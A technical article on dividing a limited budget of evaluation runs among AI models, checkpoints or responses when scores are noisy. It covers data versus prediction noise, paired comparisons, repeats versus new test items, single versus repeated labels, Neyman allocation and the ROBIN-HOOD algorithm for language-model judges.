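# Allocating repeated evaluations when the reward signal for AI systems is noisy

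## What is being allocated, and what makes a reward evaluation noisy?

People who train AI systems, or choose among them, score the options and act on the scores. Each score comes from a limited number of runs, and a second batch of runs would produce a different score. The allocation problem is how to divide a fixed number of runs among the options so that the final decision is as good as possible. Statisticians have studied versions of this problem since the 1950s under the name ranking and selection, with uses in agriculture, medicine and computer simulation. Machine-learning researchers call much the same task best-arm identification, after a gambler who wants to find which of a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") has the highest average payout.

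A candidate is one of the options, which may be a trained model, a checkpoint saved during training, a prompt or a single response. An item is one test question or task. An evaluator produces the score and may be an automatic check, a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), a language model acting as judge, or a human rater. An evaluation is one scored run of one candidate on one item, and the budget is measured in evaluations.

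Suppose a team has trained eight policies for repairing software faults. A policy is a model viewed as a rule for choosing what to do next. In each evaluation, a policy attempts one repair, and the program's tests return 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The team can run 4,000 evaluations and must then deploy one policy. An equal split would give each policy 500 evaluations. Whether that is sensible depends on where the randomness comes from and what the team wants the scores for.

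### Where the variation comes from

Any 500 faults are a sample from all the faults the team might have used, and another 500 would be a little easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness in their answers. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. For a model that can answer half of all such questions, the number correct in a sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that one model is better. Running both models again on the same questions would give exactly the same scores, so it would not help the team tell whether the lead came from the choice of questions.

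A candidate's results can also vary on the same item. A language model normally draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from a probability distribution, so the same policy may repair a fault on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise, and repeating the same item does average it out. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centric language models, describes three runs per benchmark with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark, with only 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

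A small spread across seeds can understate the uncertainty in a score. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, the standard deviation across three seeds was under half a point on all five tasks. But all three runs used the same items, so that figure excludes the uncertainty from item sampling, which the benchmark's developers consider larger.

A language-model judge adds its own randomness. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, note that one judge gives the same response different scores on different queries, and that the variance depends heavily on the item. They illustrate this with a variance of about 0.0001 for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and about 10 for an answer about effective leadership. Averaging scores over more queries reduces this noise. The *Jais 3* evaluation avoided it by having the judges decode greedily, taking the most probable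 token every time. However, a greedy judge returns one fixed verdict even on a borderline answer, where sampling would have produced a mix of verdicts.

Two judges can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree. Repeating evaluations with one judge doesn't reduce this disagreement; only adding judges does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the disagreement among three language models judging 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' general severity made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean score and item-specific disagreement another 16.7%, while noise between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. These shares may well be different for human raters. Also, 94% of the verdicts in this sample were "safe", so most of the disagreement came from a small number of borderline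 responses.

The training seed sets the random starting values and the order of the data. Its effect is part of a model's true quality if the team will deploy the exact model it tested, but it is noise if the team wants to know which training recipe is better. Only averaging over new training runs reduces this noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs of one recipe was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 items.

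Some apparent seed effects are prediction noise, though. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labelled training problems by difficulty, using 32 sampled responses. Labels from independently trained seeds had an overlap of 0.751 (shared members as a fraction of all members), but two labellings from the same checkpoint reached only 0.798. Response sampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between seeds. I see no conflict between the two results, since the first study used greedy decoding on a fixed benchmark, so only training could vary. Retraining a large model several times is often too expensive, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of a single run as a cheaper proxy.

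### Standard error and the law of total variance

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be a candidate's scores on $n$ evaluations. Their mean $\bar s$ estimates the candidate's true quality $\mu$, its average score over all the items it might face. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance of a single score from $\mu$. For a pass-or-fail score with success rate $p$, it equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.2275 when $p = 0.65$. The standard error is the standard deviation of $\bar s$, or roughly how far $\bar s$ tends to land from $\mu$.

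Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of $n$ scores has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$ and hence

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

High and low errors partly cancel, so the total error in $n$ evaluations grows only as $\sqrt n$, while averaging divides it by $n$. For a policy with a 65% success rate, the standard error of the average is 4.8 percentage points after 100 evaluations, 2.4 after 400 and 1.2 after 1,600. Halving the standard error requires four times as many evaluations.

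All of this assumes that scores are independent. Many questions in the reading benchmark DROP share a passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a standard error of 1.34 after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of noise that Wang names. Writing $x$ for the item,

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x)\big].$$

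The first term, data noise, is the variance between items in the candidate's average score. The second, prediction noise, is the variance of repeated scores on one item, averaged over items. Miller gives an example in which the candidate's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Data noise is then 1/12 and prediction noise is 1/6, which add up to 1/4, the variance of a fair coin flip. With $K$ repeats of each item, the second term falls to $1/(6K)$ while the first stays at 1/12. Adding items shrinks the contribution of both terms, so deciding how to split a budget between items and repeats requires comparing the two.

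Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from repeated attempts. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On the task about simple tables, the models' results varied more between questions and less from one attempt to the next than on the task about formal logic. NIST also separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A team can ignore data noise if it cares only about the fixed benchmark, but the team with eight policies has to account for it because its users will bring new faults.

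Miller advises against setting the candidate's sampling temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. In his true-or-false example, with success chances again spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding rounds every chance to 0 or 1. This removes prediction noise but triples data noise from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated evaluations can't reduce any of the noise that remains. The rounding can also change the average score, in which case the team has measured a different policy from the one it meant to deploy.

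### Error that averaging leaves in place

Averaging independent evaluations reduces noise but doesn't remove systematic error, which recurs in every evaluation. Suppose a language-model judge that favours long explanations replaces the software tests. Policy A truly succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 65%, but the judge passes 68% of A's work because A writes at length. It passes 65% of B's work, which is the correct rate. With 50 evaluations of each policy, the team picks A, the worse policy, about 62% of the time. This rises to 84% with 500 evaluations of each and 99.9% with 5,000.

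Whether an error is systematic or noise depends on what the team resamples between evaluations. One judge's severity is a systematic error when that judge does all the scoring. Across a panel of different judges, it behaves more like noise and partly averages out, though a fault that every judge shares does not. In Messing's simulations, uncertainty intervals that ignore the choice of prompt and judge narrow around a value that may be off as items are added, so they contain the true value less and less often.

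### What the scores are for

If the aim is to estimate every candidate's score well, candidates with more variable scores should get more evaluations. Saha and colleagues minimise the largest error across all the responses that a judge must score. When the variances are known, their rule gives each response a share of the queries proportional to its variance. For two responses with variances 1 and 4 and a budget of 1,000 queries, the rule assigns 200 queries to the first and 800 to the second, and both means have a standard error of 0.07. An even split would give standard errors of 0.04 and 0.09.

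When the goal is instead to pick the best policy, further evaluations should go to those that could still turn out to be best. If one of the eight policies has passed 10 of its first 50 tests while several others have passed more than 30, the team has little reason to learn whether that policy's true pass rate is 20% or 25%.

Reinforcement learning has a third aim, which is to use the scores to change the model. Many methods compare several attempts at the same prompt and make the better ones more likely. Evaluations are useful to these methods when some attempts pass and others fail. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, the comparison gives no direction for the change, even if the team now knows the success rate precisely.

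For the second aim there are two standard measures of success. The probability of correct selection is the chance that the candidate chosen at the end is truly the best. The other is simple regret, which Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, also call expected opportunity cost: the average shortfall in true quality of the chosen candidate against the best one. Write $\mu^*$ for the best true quality, $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap of candidate $i$, and $J$ for the choice. Then

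$$\text{simple regret} = \mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\mu_J] = \sum_i \Delta_i \Pr(J = i).$$

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two trials to explain when this is the right quantity. In a trial on gravely ill patients, every poor treatment does harm during the test, whereas a cosmetics firm testing several creams cares only about the one it finally sells. Offline evaluation of AI policies usually resembles the cosmetics trial, because a failed run uses about as many resources as a successful one.

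Bubeck and colleagues also object that a right-or-wrong criterion ignores how close the choice was. If two policies differ by 0.1 points, 500 evaluations of each give barely a 51% chance of picking the better one, yet the simple regret is under 0.05 points. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) formally sets out one remedy, which is to choose a difference $\delta$ too small to matter and require a high probability of correct selection only when the best candidate leads by at least $\delta$.

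Medium-sized gaps between policies cause the largest average loss, because a wrong choice matters little when the gap is tiny and is unlikely when the gap is wide. The formula of Chick and colleagues puts the worst gap at about 2.3 percentage points for two policies with success rates near these and 500 evaluations each. At that gap, the team would choose the worse policy 23% of the time and lose half a percentage point of success rate on average.

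### Choosing between 60% and 65%

Take two of the eight policies, with true success rates of 60% and 65%, and give each $n$ independent evaluations. The observed difference has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of $(0.24 + 0.2275)/n$, so its standard error is $0.684/\sqrt n$. The team chooses correctly whenever the observed difference falls on the right side of zero. By the bell-curve approximation that Chick and colleagues use,

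$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05\sqrt n}{0.684}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For 95% the bracket must reach 1.645, which gives $n = 1.645^2 \times 0.4675 / 0.05^2 \approx 506$.

A significance test requires a larger sample. At the usual 5% level, the team may declare a difference only if the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time (the test's power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Miller's sample-size formula then gives $n = 2.80^2 \times 0.4675 / 0.05^2$, or about 1,470.

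| Evaluations of each policy | Chance of choosing the better one | Chance of a significant result | Simple regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 11% | 1.16 |
| 250 | 88% | 21% | 0.62 |
| 506 | 95% | 38% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 64% | 0.05 |
| 1,470 | 99.7% | 80% | 0.01 |

The comparison even favors the test, because 95% is a stricter requirement than 80%. About 130 evaluations of each policy are enough for an 80% chance of choosing correctly.

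Choosing a policy takes fewer evaluations than proving that it is better, because the team has to deploy something in any case. The test limits false claims of a difference by treating a wide range of results around zero as inconclusive, which doesn't help a team that must pick a policy. If the two policies are equal, either choice is fine, and if they differ, a small observed lead is still a better guide than a coin toss. A team that wants to publish the claim that one policy beats the other needs the larger number of evaluations.

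Both numbers assume separate items for each policy. If the two policies attempt the same items and tend to fail on the same ones, part of the item noise cancels in the difference between their scores. A correlation of 0.3 between the scores would reduce 506 to roughly 355. The size of the gap matters far more. Separating 64% from 65% with the same 95% confidence takes about 12,400 independent evaluations of each policy.

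A 95% chance of choosing correctly is not a natural target either when evaluations cost money. Chick and colleagues choose the sample size that minimises the cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong choice. In one of their examples, which compares an uncertain option with a known standard, each observation costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000. The best fixed sample size is 207, even though it leads to the wrong choice about 39% of the time when the true difference is 2,000. Reducing that error rate to 5% would be worthwhile only if observations cost less than about a thousandth as much.

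Comparing all eight policies makes a mistake more likely, because any of the weaker ones could get the highest score by luck. Suppose one policy succeeds 65% of the time and the other seven succeed 60% of the time. Splitting the 4,000 evaluations equally, with 500 for each policy, then identifies the best one only about 79% of the time.

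## Should the budget buy more test items or more repeats of each?

With 500 evaluations per policy, the team could try 500 faults once each or 125 faults four times each. Let $D$ be the data noise and $P$ the prediction noise, both as variances of a single score. Averaging $K$ repeats of each item divides only $P$ by $K$, while averaging over $N$ independently chosen items divides both terms by $N$:

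$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{N}\left(D + \frac{P}{K}\right).$$

Suppose first that new items are free and every run costs the same. A budget of $B$ runs then covers $N = B/K$ items, and the variance becomes $(KD + P)/B$. Each extra repeat per item adds $D/B$ to the variance, so one run per item is best, however much the policy's answers to the same item vary. In Miller's example, where $D = 1/12$ and $P = 1/6$, running 500 items once each gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, while running 125 items four times each gives 3.2.

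### When new items cost money

New items are rarely free. For a new software fault, someone has to find the fault, set up a working copy of the program and write the tests. Let $c_x$ be the cost of obtaining an item and $c_r$ the cost of one run. A budget $C$ then pays for $N = C/(c_x + K c_r)$ items, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{C}\left(D + \frac{P}{K}\right)(c_x + K c_r) = \frac{1}{C}\left(D c_x + P c_r + K D c_r + \frac{P c_x}{K}\right).$$

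Only the last two terms depend on $K$. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_x}{c_r}\cdot\frac{P}{D}}.$$

If a new item costs as much as eight runs and prediction noise is twice data noise, the best number of repeats is $\sqrt{8 \times 2} = 4$. Using two or eight repeats instead raises the variance by only 11%, so rough cost estimates are good enough, but using one or sixteen raises it by 50%. When the formula gives a value below 1, it is best to run each item once.

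The team also needs estimates of $D$ and $P$, which requires running each pilot item at least twice. The variance between repeats of the same item, averaged over items, estimates $P$. The variance between the item averages estimates $D + P/K$, so the team subtracts $P/K$ to get $D$. Wang tested this subtraction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per problem from each of two models. Without it, the estimated data noise of the comparison was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

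The standard deviation of overall scores across a few runs of the whole benchmark is a common but poor estimate of prediction noise, because it ignores the results on individual questions. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, Wang found that its variance was about 500 times that of the question-level estimate.

### Judging one output again, or generating another

A language-model judge's own randomness adds a third level. Let $Q$ be the variance of repeated judgements of one output, averaged over outputs. If the candidate produces $K$ outputs for each of $N$ items and the judge scores each output $R$ times, then

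$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{N}\left(D + \frac{P}{K} + \frac{Q}{KR}\right).$$

Suppose that an output costs $c_g$ to generate and $c_j$ to judge once. An output with $R$ judgements costs $c_g + R c_j$ and contributes a variance of $P + Q/R$. This is the same trade-off as before, one level down, and the same algebra gives

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_j}\cdot\frac{Q}{P}}.$$

A second judgement is worth buying only if $Q c_g$ exceeds $2 P c_j$. If an agent's attempt at a repair costs \$2, a judge call costs 2 cents, and $Q$ is a quarter of $P$, the best number of judgements per attempt is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$. For a short chat answer that costs no more to generate than to judge, the same ratio of $Q$ to $P$ gives at most 0.5, so the team should generate new answers and judge each one once. Judging a new answer helps average out both generation noise and judge noise, whereas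 judging an old answer again averages out only judge noise.

When $R$ is at its best value, the best number of outputs per item is $\sqrt{(c_x/c_g)(P/D)}$. This number doesn't depend on the judge's noise or price, so the team can choose the number of judgements first and then use the two-level rule for the rest.

Repeated calls to one judge reduce only $Q$, which was negligible in Messing's safety data compared with the differences in severity between judges. If $M$ judges each score every output and their severity has variance $S$, these differences add $S/M$ to the variance of a candidate's score, and adding items doesn't reduce that term. The differences cancel when we subtract one candidate's score from another's, provided the same judges score both candidates and each judge is equally severe with both.

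### Comparing candidates on the same items

Item difficulty also cancels in part when two candidates attempt the same items. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two scores on each item and averages these differences. For candidates $A$ and $B$, the two kinds of noise in the difference are

$$D_{A-B} = D_A + D_B - 2\operatorname{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[B \mid x]\big), \qquad P_{A-B} = P_A + P_B.$$

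The covariance is large if the same items are hard for both candidates, so pairing can remove most of the data noise. It does not reduce the prediction noise, because the candidates' random draws on an item are independent. Repeats become more useful after pairing because prediction noise then makes up a larger share of the remaining noise.

Wang measured both components on more than 100,000 pairs of models, comparing every model on a benchmark with every other. The plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart because the better model is already clear. Each model answered each MATH500 question about 1,000 times, but the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, had only one answer per issue from each model.

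Across many benchmarks, the total variance of a paired difference was close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is an AI model's accuracy. Two independent scores would give $2p(1-p)$, so pairing cuts the variance by about half. Wang explains this with a simple statistical model in which each question has its own chance of success, which two similar AI models share. These chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, so they are usually near 0 or 1. Each score then has data noise of $p(1-p)/2$ and prediction noise of the same size. Subtracting the scores removes all the data noise and adds the two prediction terms, which gives $p(1-p)$.

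HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, shows how much pairing and averaging can each achieve. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy, Wang gives these figures in percentage points:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
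| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing requires no extra runs if both models have already answered the same problems. But as Wang points out, the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used unpaired intervals of about 7 points either side of each score. With that method, a lead has to exceed roughly 10 points to be statistically significant, and many of the leads in the report are smaller.

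Prediction noise was usually the larger part of the noise that remained after pairing. On MATH500, the standard error from prediction noise was typically more than twice that from data noise, so $P$ was more than four times $D$. For training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large, so $P$ was about 36 times $D$. With that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to just under a quarter of its single-answer value. When Wang averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints in one such comparison, one run's lead over the other rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

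A team comparing two policies on 500 fixed faults can calculate how much it would gain from repeats. If the paired variance is 0.25 and prediction noise ($P$) is four times data noise ($D$), then $D = 0.05$ and $P = 0.2$.

| Runs per fault | Total runs of each policy | Standard error, 500 fixed faults (points) | Standard error, a new fault for every run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
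| 4 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Four runs per fault reduce the standard error by 37%, and sixteen halve it. Data noise keeps it above 1.0 however many times each fault is run. If the team could get new faults, running 2,000 different ones once each would give the same standard error as running 500 sixteen times each, with a quarter of the runs.

Prediction noise isn't always larger than data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a sampling temperature of 0.8, but data noise was larger at 0.2, with a similar total. Pairing also helps less on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, because their lucky guesses don't fall on the same items. All of Wang's data come from tasks scored right or wrong, so the ratios may differ for graded judgements.

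An average over repeats is also useful only if the average is what matters. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but given a reliable verifier and enough attempts, the first would solve every problem while the second would still solve only half.

### One label or several

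Test-set builders face a similar choice when they pay people to label items. Because annotators make mistakes, builders often collect three or five labels per item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for a large enough budget, collecting a single label per item gives the best chance of picking the better of two classifiers that answer yes or no.

Three labels per item are enough to illustrate their argument. Suppose each label is correct with probability $q$, which is above one half, and the better classifier leads by $\varepsilon$ in true accuracy. With one label per item, its expected lead on the test set is $(2q-1)\varepsilon$, because each wrong label credits the wrong classifier. The majority of three labels is correct with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, which multiplies the expected lead by $1 + 2q(1-q)$, a factor of at most 1.5. Spending the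 same money on three times as many items multiplies the lead relative to the noise by $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.73, so single labels are the better choice.

Suppose two classifiers have accuracies of 75% and 80% and make errors independently, labels are correct 80% of the time, and the budget covers 1,500 labels. By the normal approximation, the better classifier scores higher about 97% of the time with 1,500 items labeled once each, and about 93% of the time with 500 items labeled three times each.

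The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare error shrinks as the sample grows. The proof applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for every budget. In a numerical search over nearly five billion settings, a single label per item was consistently best.

They also list exceptions. Several labels per item can be worthwhile when unlabelled items are expensive, or when the aim is to measure a classifier's accuracy exactly instead of ranking it. The most serious exception is label errors that favour the worse classifier, for example because it trained on part of the test set and learned the wrong labels. The better classifier's expected lead can then be negative, and a larger test set makes choosing the worse one more likely. Taking the majority of several labels per item can correct this if the labels are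 right more often than not.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same recommendation by experiment for human ratings of text, in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators rating each of the 181 documents. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked for each pair of studies whether every significant difference between systems in the first had the same direction in the second. Rating $n$ documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating $n/2$ documents twice.

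At least for rankings by average score with independent rating errors, the two-level formula supports using a fixed number of ratings on more documents rather than on repeats, however noisy the raters are. Rating $n$ documents once gives a variance of $(D+P)/n$, while rating half as many twice gives $(2D+P)/n$, so the advantage is slight if $D$ is small. Riley and colleagues expected the answer to depend on whether raters or documents contributed more noise. In their study, pairing, which gives all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater, roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. Their raters were experts, and they measured whether rankings repeat, which doesn't guarantee that the rankings are correct.

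These results and Wang's advice to average many answers per question rest on different assumptions about the supply of items. In both studies of labelling, a team that saves on repeats can spend the savings on new items. Wang takes the benchmark as given, so a team using SWE-bench Verified is limited to its 500 questions. Someone designing a test from cheap items should collect as many as possible and use each one once. Someone using a published test should run every item once and then spend the rest of the budget on repeats. Tests of AI agents tend to fall in between, because new tasks can be created but are expensive. Wang notes that leading ones often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has fewer than 100.

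### Labels for training

The evidence is more mixed when the labels are used to train a model. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, assumed that unlabelled examples were free and calculated that, with two classes, one label per example is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Their method first trains a model on the raw labels. It then estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and trains again with the labels weighted by that reliability.

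With this method, single labels worked best in experiments even when workers were much less reliable than the threshold. The experiments used fixed budgets of 1.2 million simulated labels for ImageNet and 35,000 real labels for MS-COCO, both image collections. In both cases, the model trained on the most images, with one label each, had the lowest error.

An older method for combining labels gave a different result when Khetan and colleagues simulated a pool in which only one worker in five was reliable and the rest guessed. It improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though there were fewer images. The method estimates reliability from agreement among workers, so with one label per image it has nothing to compare and treats every worker as perfect.

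Repeats can be the better choice when labels are very noisy. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained models to compare poker hands. The outcome of a single deal is a poor guide to which hand is stronger, because it also depends on the cards still to come. They also added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became increasingly important compared with adding new ones. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared ways of spending 12,000 annotations, including labelling 4,000 examples three times each. But Dorner and Hardt summarise its evidence as favouring single labels for fine-tuning modern language models at realistic noise levels.

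This is consistent with the theorem on comparing classifiers. A test score is an average, so errors on different items partly cancel, whatever their rate. Errors in training labels aren't guaranteed to cancel, since a model can learn a wrong label as easily as a right one. The damage depends on the noise level and the learning method, so a team collecting training labels should try both options on a small sample before committing its budget.

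### Items with unequal noise

The formulas so far give every item the same number of repeats, but a policy may solve one fault every time and another only on half of its attempts. Consider a fixed set of $m$ items, where repeated scores on item $i$ have standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the team runs that item $n_i$ times. The prediction noise in the average over all items is then

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}.$$

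One more run of item $i$ lowers $\sigma_i^2/n_i$ by about $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. The team can improve any allocation by moving runs from items where this reduction is small to items where it is large, until the reduction is the same everywhere. At that point $n_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$. This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

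If some items cost more to run than others, the same argument applied to the variance reduction per dollar makes $n_i$ proportional to $\sigma_i$ divided by the square root of the cost of one run of item $i$.

A team that needs an accurate score for every item aims instead to minimize the largest standard error. If one item has a larger standard error than the others, moving runs to it lowers the maximum, so the best allocation makes $\sigma_i^2/n_i$ equal across items. This gives the variance-proportional rule of Saha and colleagues, $n_i = B\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$.

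Suppose a judge's scores for three responses have standard deviations of 0.2, 1 and 2, and the team can make 1,008 calls, a number chosen to make all the shares whole.

| | Even split | Neyman | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for the response with $\sigma = 0.2$ | 336 | 63 | 8 |
| Calls for the response with $\sigma = 1$ | 336 | 315 | 200 |
| Calls for the response with $\sigma = 2$ | 336 | 630 | 800 |
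| Largest standard error of any response | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.071 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.041 |

The worst-case rule estimates the average no better than an even split does, because both give the average a variance of $\sum_j\sigma_j^2/(mB)$ for any set of standard deviations. A team that wants only a candidate's average score therefore gains nothing by estimating variances to apply the worst-case rule.

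Neyman allocation helps most when items differ greatly in noise, which is less common with pass-or-fail scores. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an item with a 50% success rate and still 0.3 for one with a 90% success rate. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example, allocating repeats with perfect knowledge of those rates lowers the prediction noise in the average by only about 7%.

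In practice the team has to estimate the standard deviations, and early estimates can be badly wrong. An item with a 90% success rate passes all of its first three runs 73% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a rule based on this estimate would never run the item again.

### ROBIN and ROBIN-HOOD

Saha and colleagues turn the worst-case rule into two algorithms for querying a language-model judge. One of them, ROBIN, assumes the variances are known. It queries each response once, then repeatedly queries whichever response has the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. In the example above, these ratios start at 0.04, 1 and 4. The third response gets all the next queries until its ratio falls to that of the second. The first response doesn't get its second query until the second response has had about 25 and the third about 100. When the budget runs out, each response has received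 its share under the worst-case rule, up to rounding.

If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance $\sigma_i^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest error among the $m$ responses is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\log\frac{2m}{\delta}}.$$

(The printed theorem omits the factor of 2, but the proof includes it.) For the three responses and 1,008 calls, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.22 with 95% probability. The same argument gives 0.34 for an even split.

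ROBIN-HOOD is the version for unknown variances, and it works as follows:

1. Query every response $t_0$ times and compute the sample variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$ of its scores.
2. Increase each estimate to a cautious upper value, $\bar V_i = \hat\sigma_i^2 / \big(1 - \sqrt{4\log(4mB/\delta)/n_i}\big)$, which moves closer to the estimate as $n_i$ grows.
3. Query the response with the largest $\bar V_i/n_i$, then update its average and its variance estimate.
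4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Using the upper value keeps a response from getting too few repeats because its first few scores happened to be close together. For Gaussian noise and $t_0 = 16\log(4mB/\delta)$, Saha and colleagues show that $\bar V_i$ is very likely to lie between the true variance and three times it. When it does, every response gets at least a third of its ideal share, and the error bound is only about $\sqrt 3$ times ROBIN's.

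But the guarantee requires a long warm-up. With 1,000 responses, 100,000 queries and the value of $\delta$ used in the experiments, the formula gives a warm-up of almost 400 queries per response, which adds up to about four times the entire budget. The experiments used about 20 per response, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

Saha and colleagues took 1,000 prompt–response pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each pair 30 times from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. For each query, the algorithms drew one of the 30 stored ratings at random. In all eight combinations of judge and attribute, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error after 50,000 queries was 16% to 36% lower than that of an even split. After 100,000 queries, it was 4% to 29% lower.

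The paper claims that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many queries as an even split to reach the same error, which is true in four of the eight combinations. For GPT-4.1 nano on helpfulness, ROBIN-HOOD reached an error of 0.265 with 50,000 queries, while the even split still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same attribute and with the same budgets, the even split was clearly better, with an error of 0.265 against ROBIN-HOOD's 0.314. The abstract mentions experiments on a second dataset, Summarize-From-Feedback, but the paper reports no results for it.

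The length of the warm-up matters a great deal. Saha and colleagues chose $\delta$ because it worked well in these same experiments, so a new user might see smaller gains. When they shortened the warm-up from about 20 queries per response to about 11, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 queries ROBIN-HOOD was no better than an even split. One likely cause is that step 2 multiplies the estimated variance, so an estimate of zero stays at zero. If a judge returns the same whole number throughout the warm-up, ROBIN-HOOD never queries that response again, even if one rating in ten would have been very different. The warm-up would miss such a rating about 31% of the time with 11 queries and about 12% of the time with 20. A small minimum for every variance estimate would guard against this.

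## Which candidate should be evaluated next when the aim is to find the best?

An equal split keeps evaluating candidates that are already clearly not the best. Suppose a team has four policies with true success rates of 0.70, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.40, and 2,000 evaluations to divide among them. Pass-or-fail scores at these rates have variances between 0.21 and 0.24, so the calculations below use 0.23 for all four.

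With 500 evaluations each, the fourth policy typically trails the best by ten standard errors of the difference, while the second trails by only 1.3. The team picks the best policy about 91% of the time, and when it doesn't, it nearly always picks the second. After 50 evaluations each, the fourth policy would already have trailed by about three standard errors, so most of its other 450 evaluations would have been more useful on the top two.

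### Why difficulty depends on the squared gaps

The number of evaluations needed to tell two candidates apart is proportional to the variance divided by the squared gap, as in the earlier comparison of 60% with 65%. Ruling out candidate $i$ therefore takes about $\sigma_i^2/\Delta_i^2$ evaluations of it, times a constant that depends on the confidence required. The best candidate, $b$, has to be separated from its closest rival, so $\Delta_b$ stands for the smallest gap among the others. The sum measures the difficulty of the whole problem:

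$$H = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

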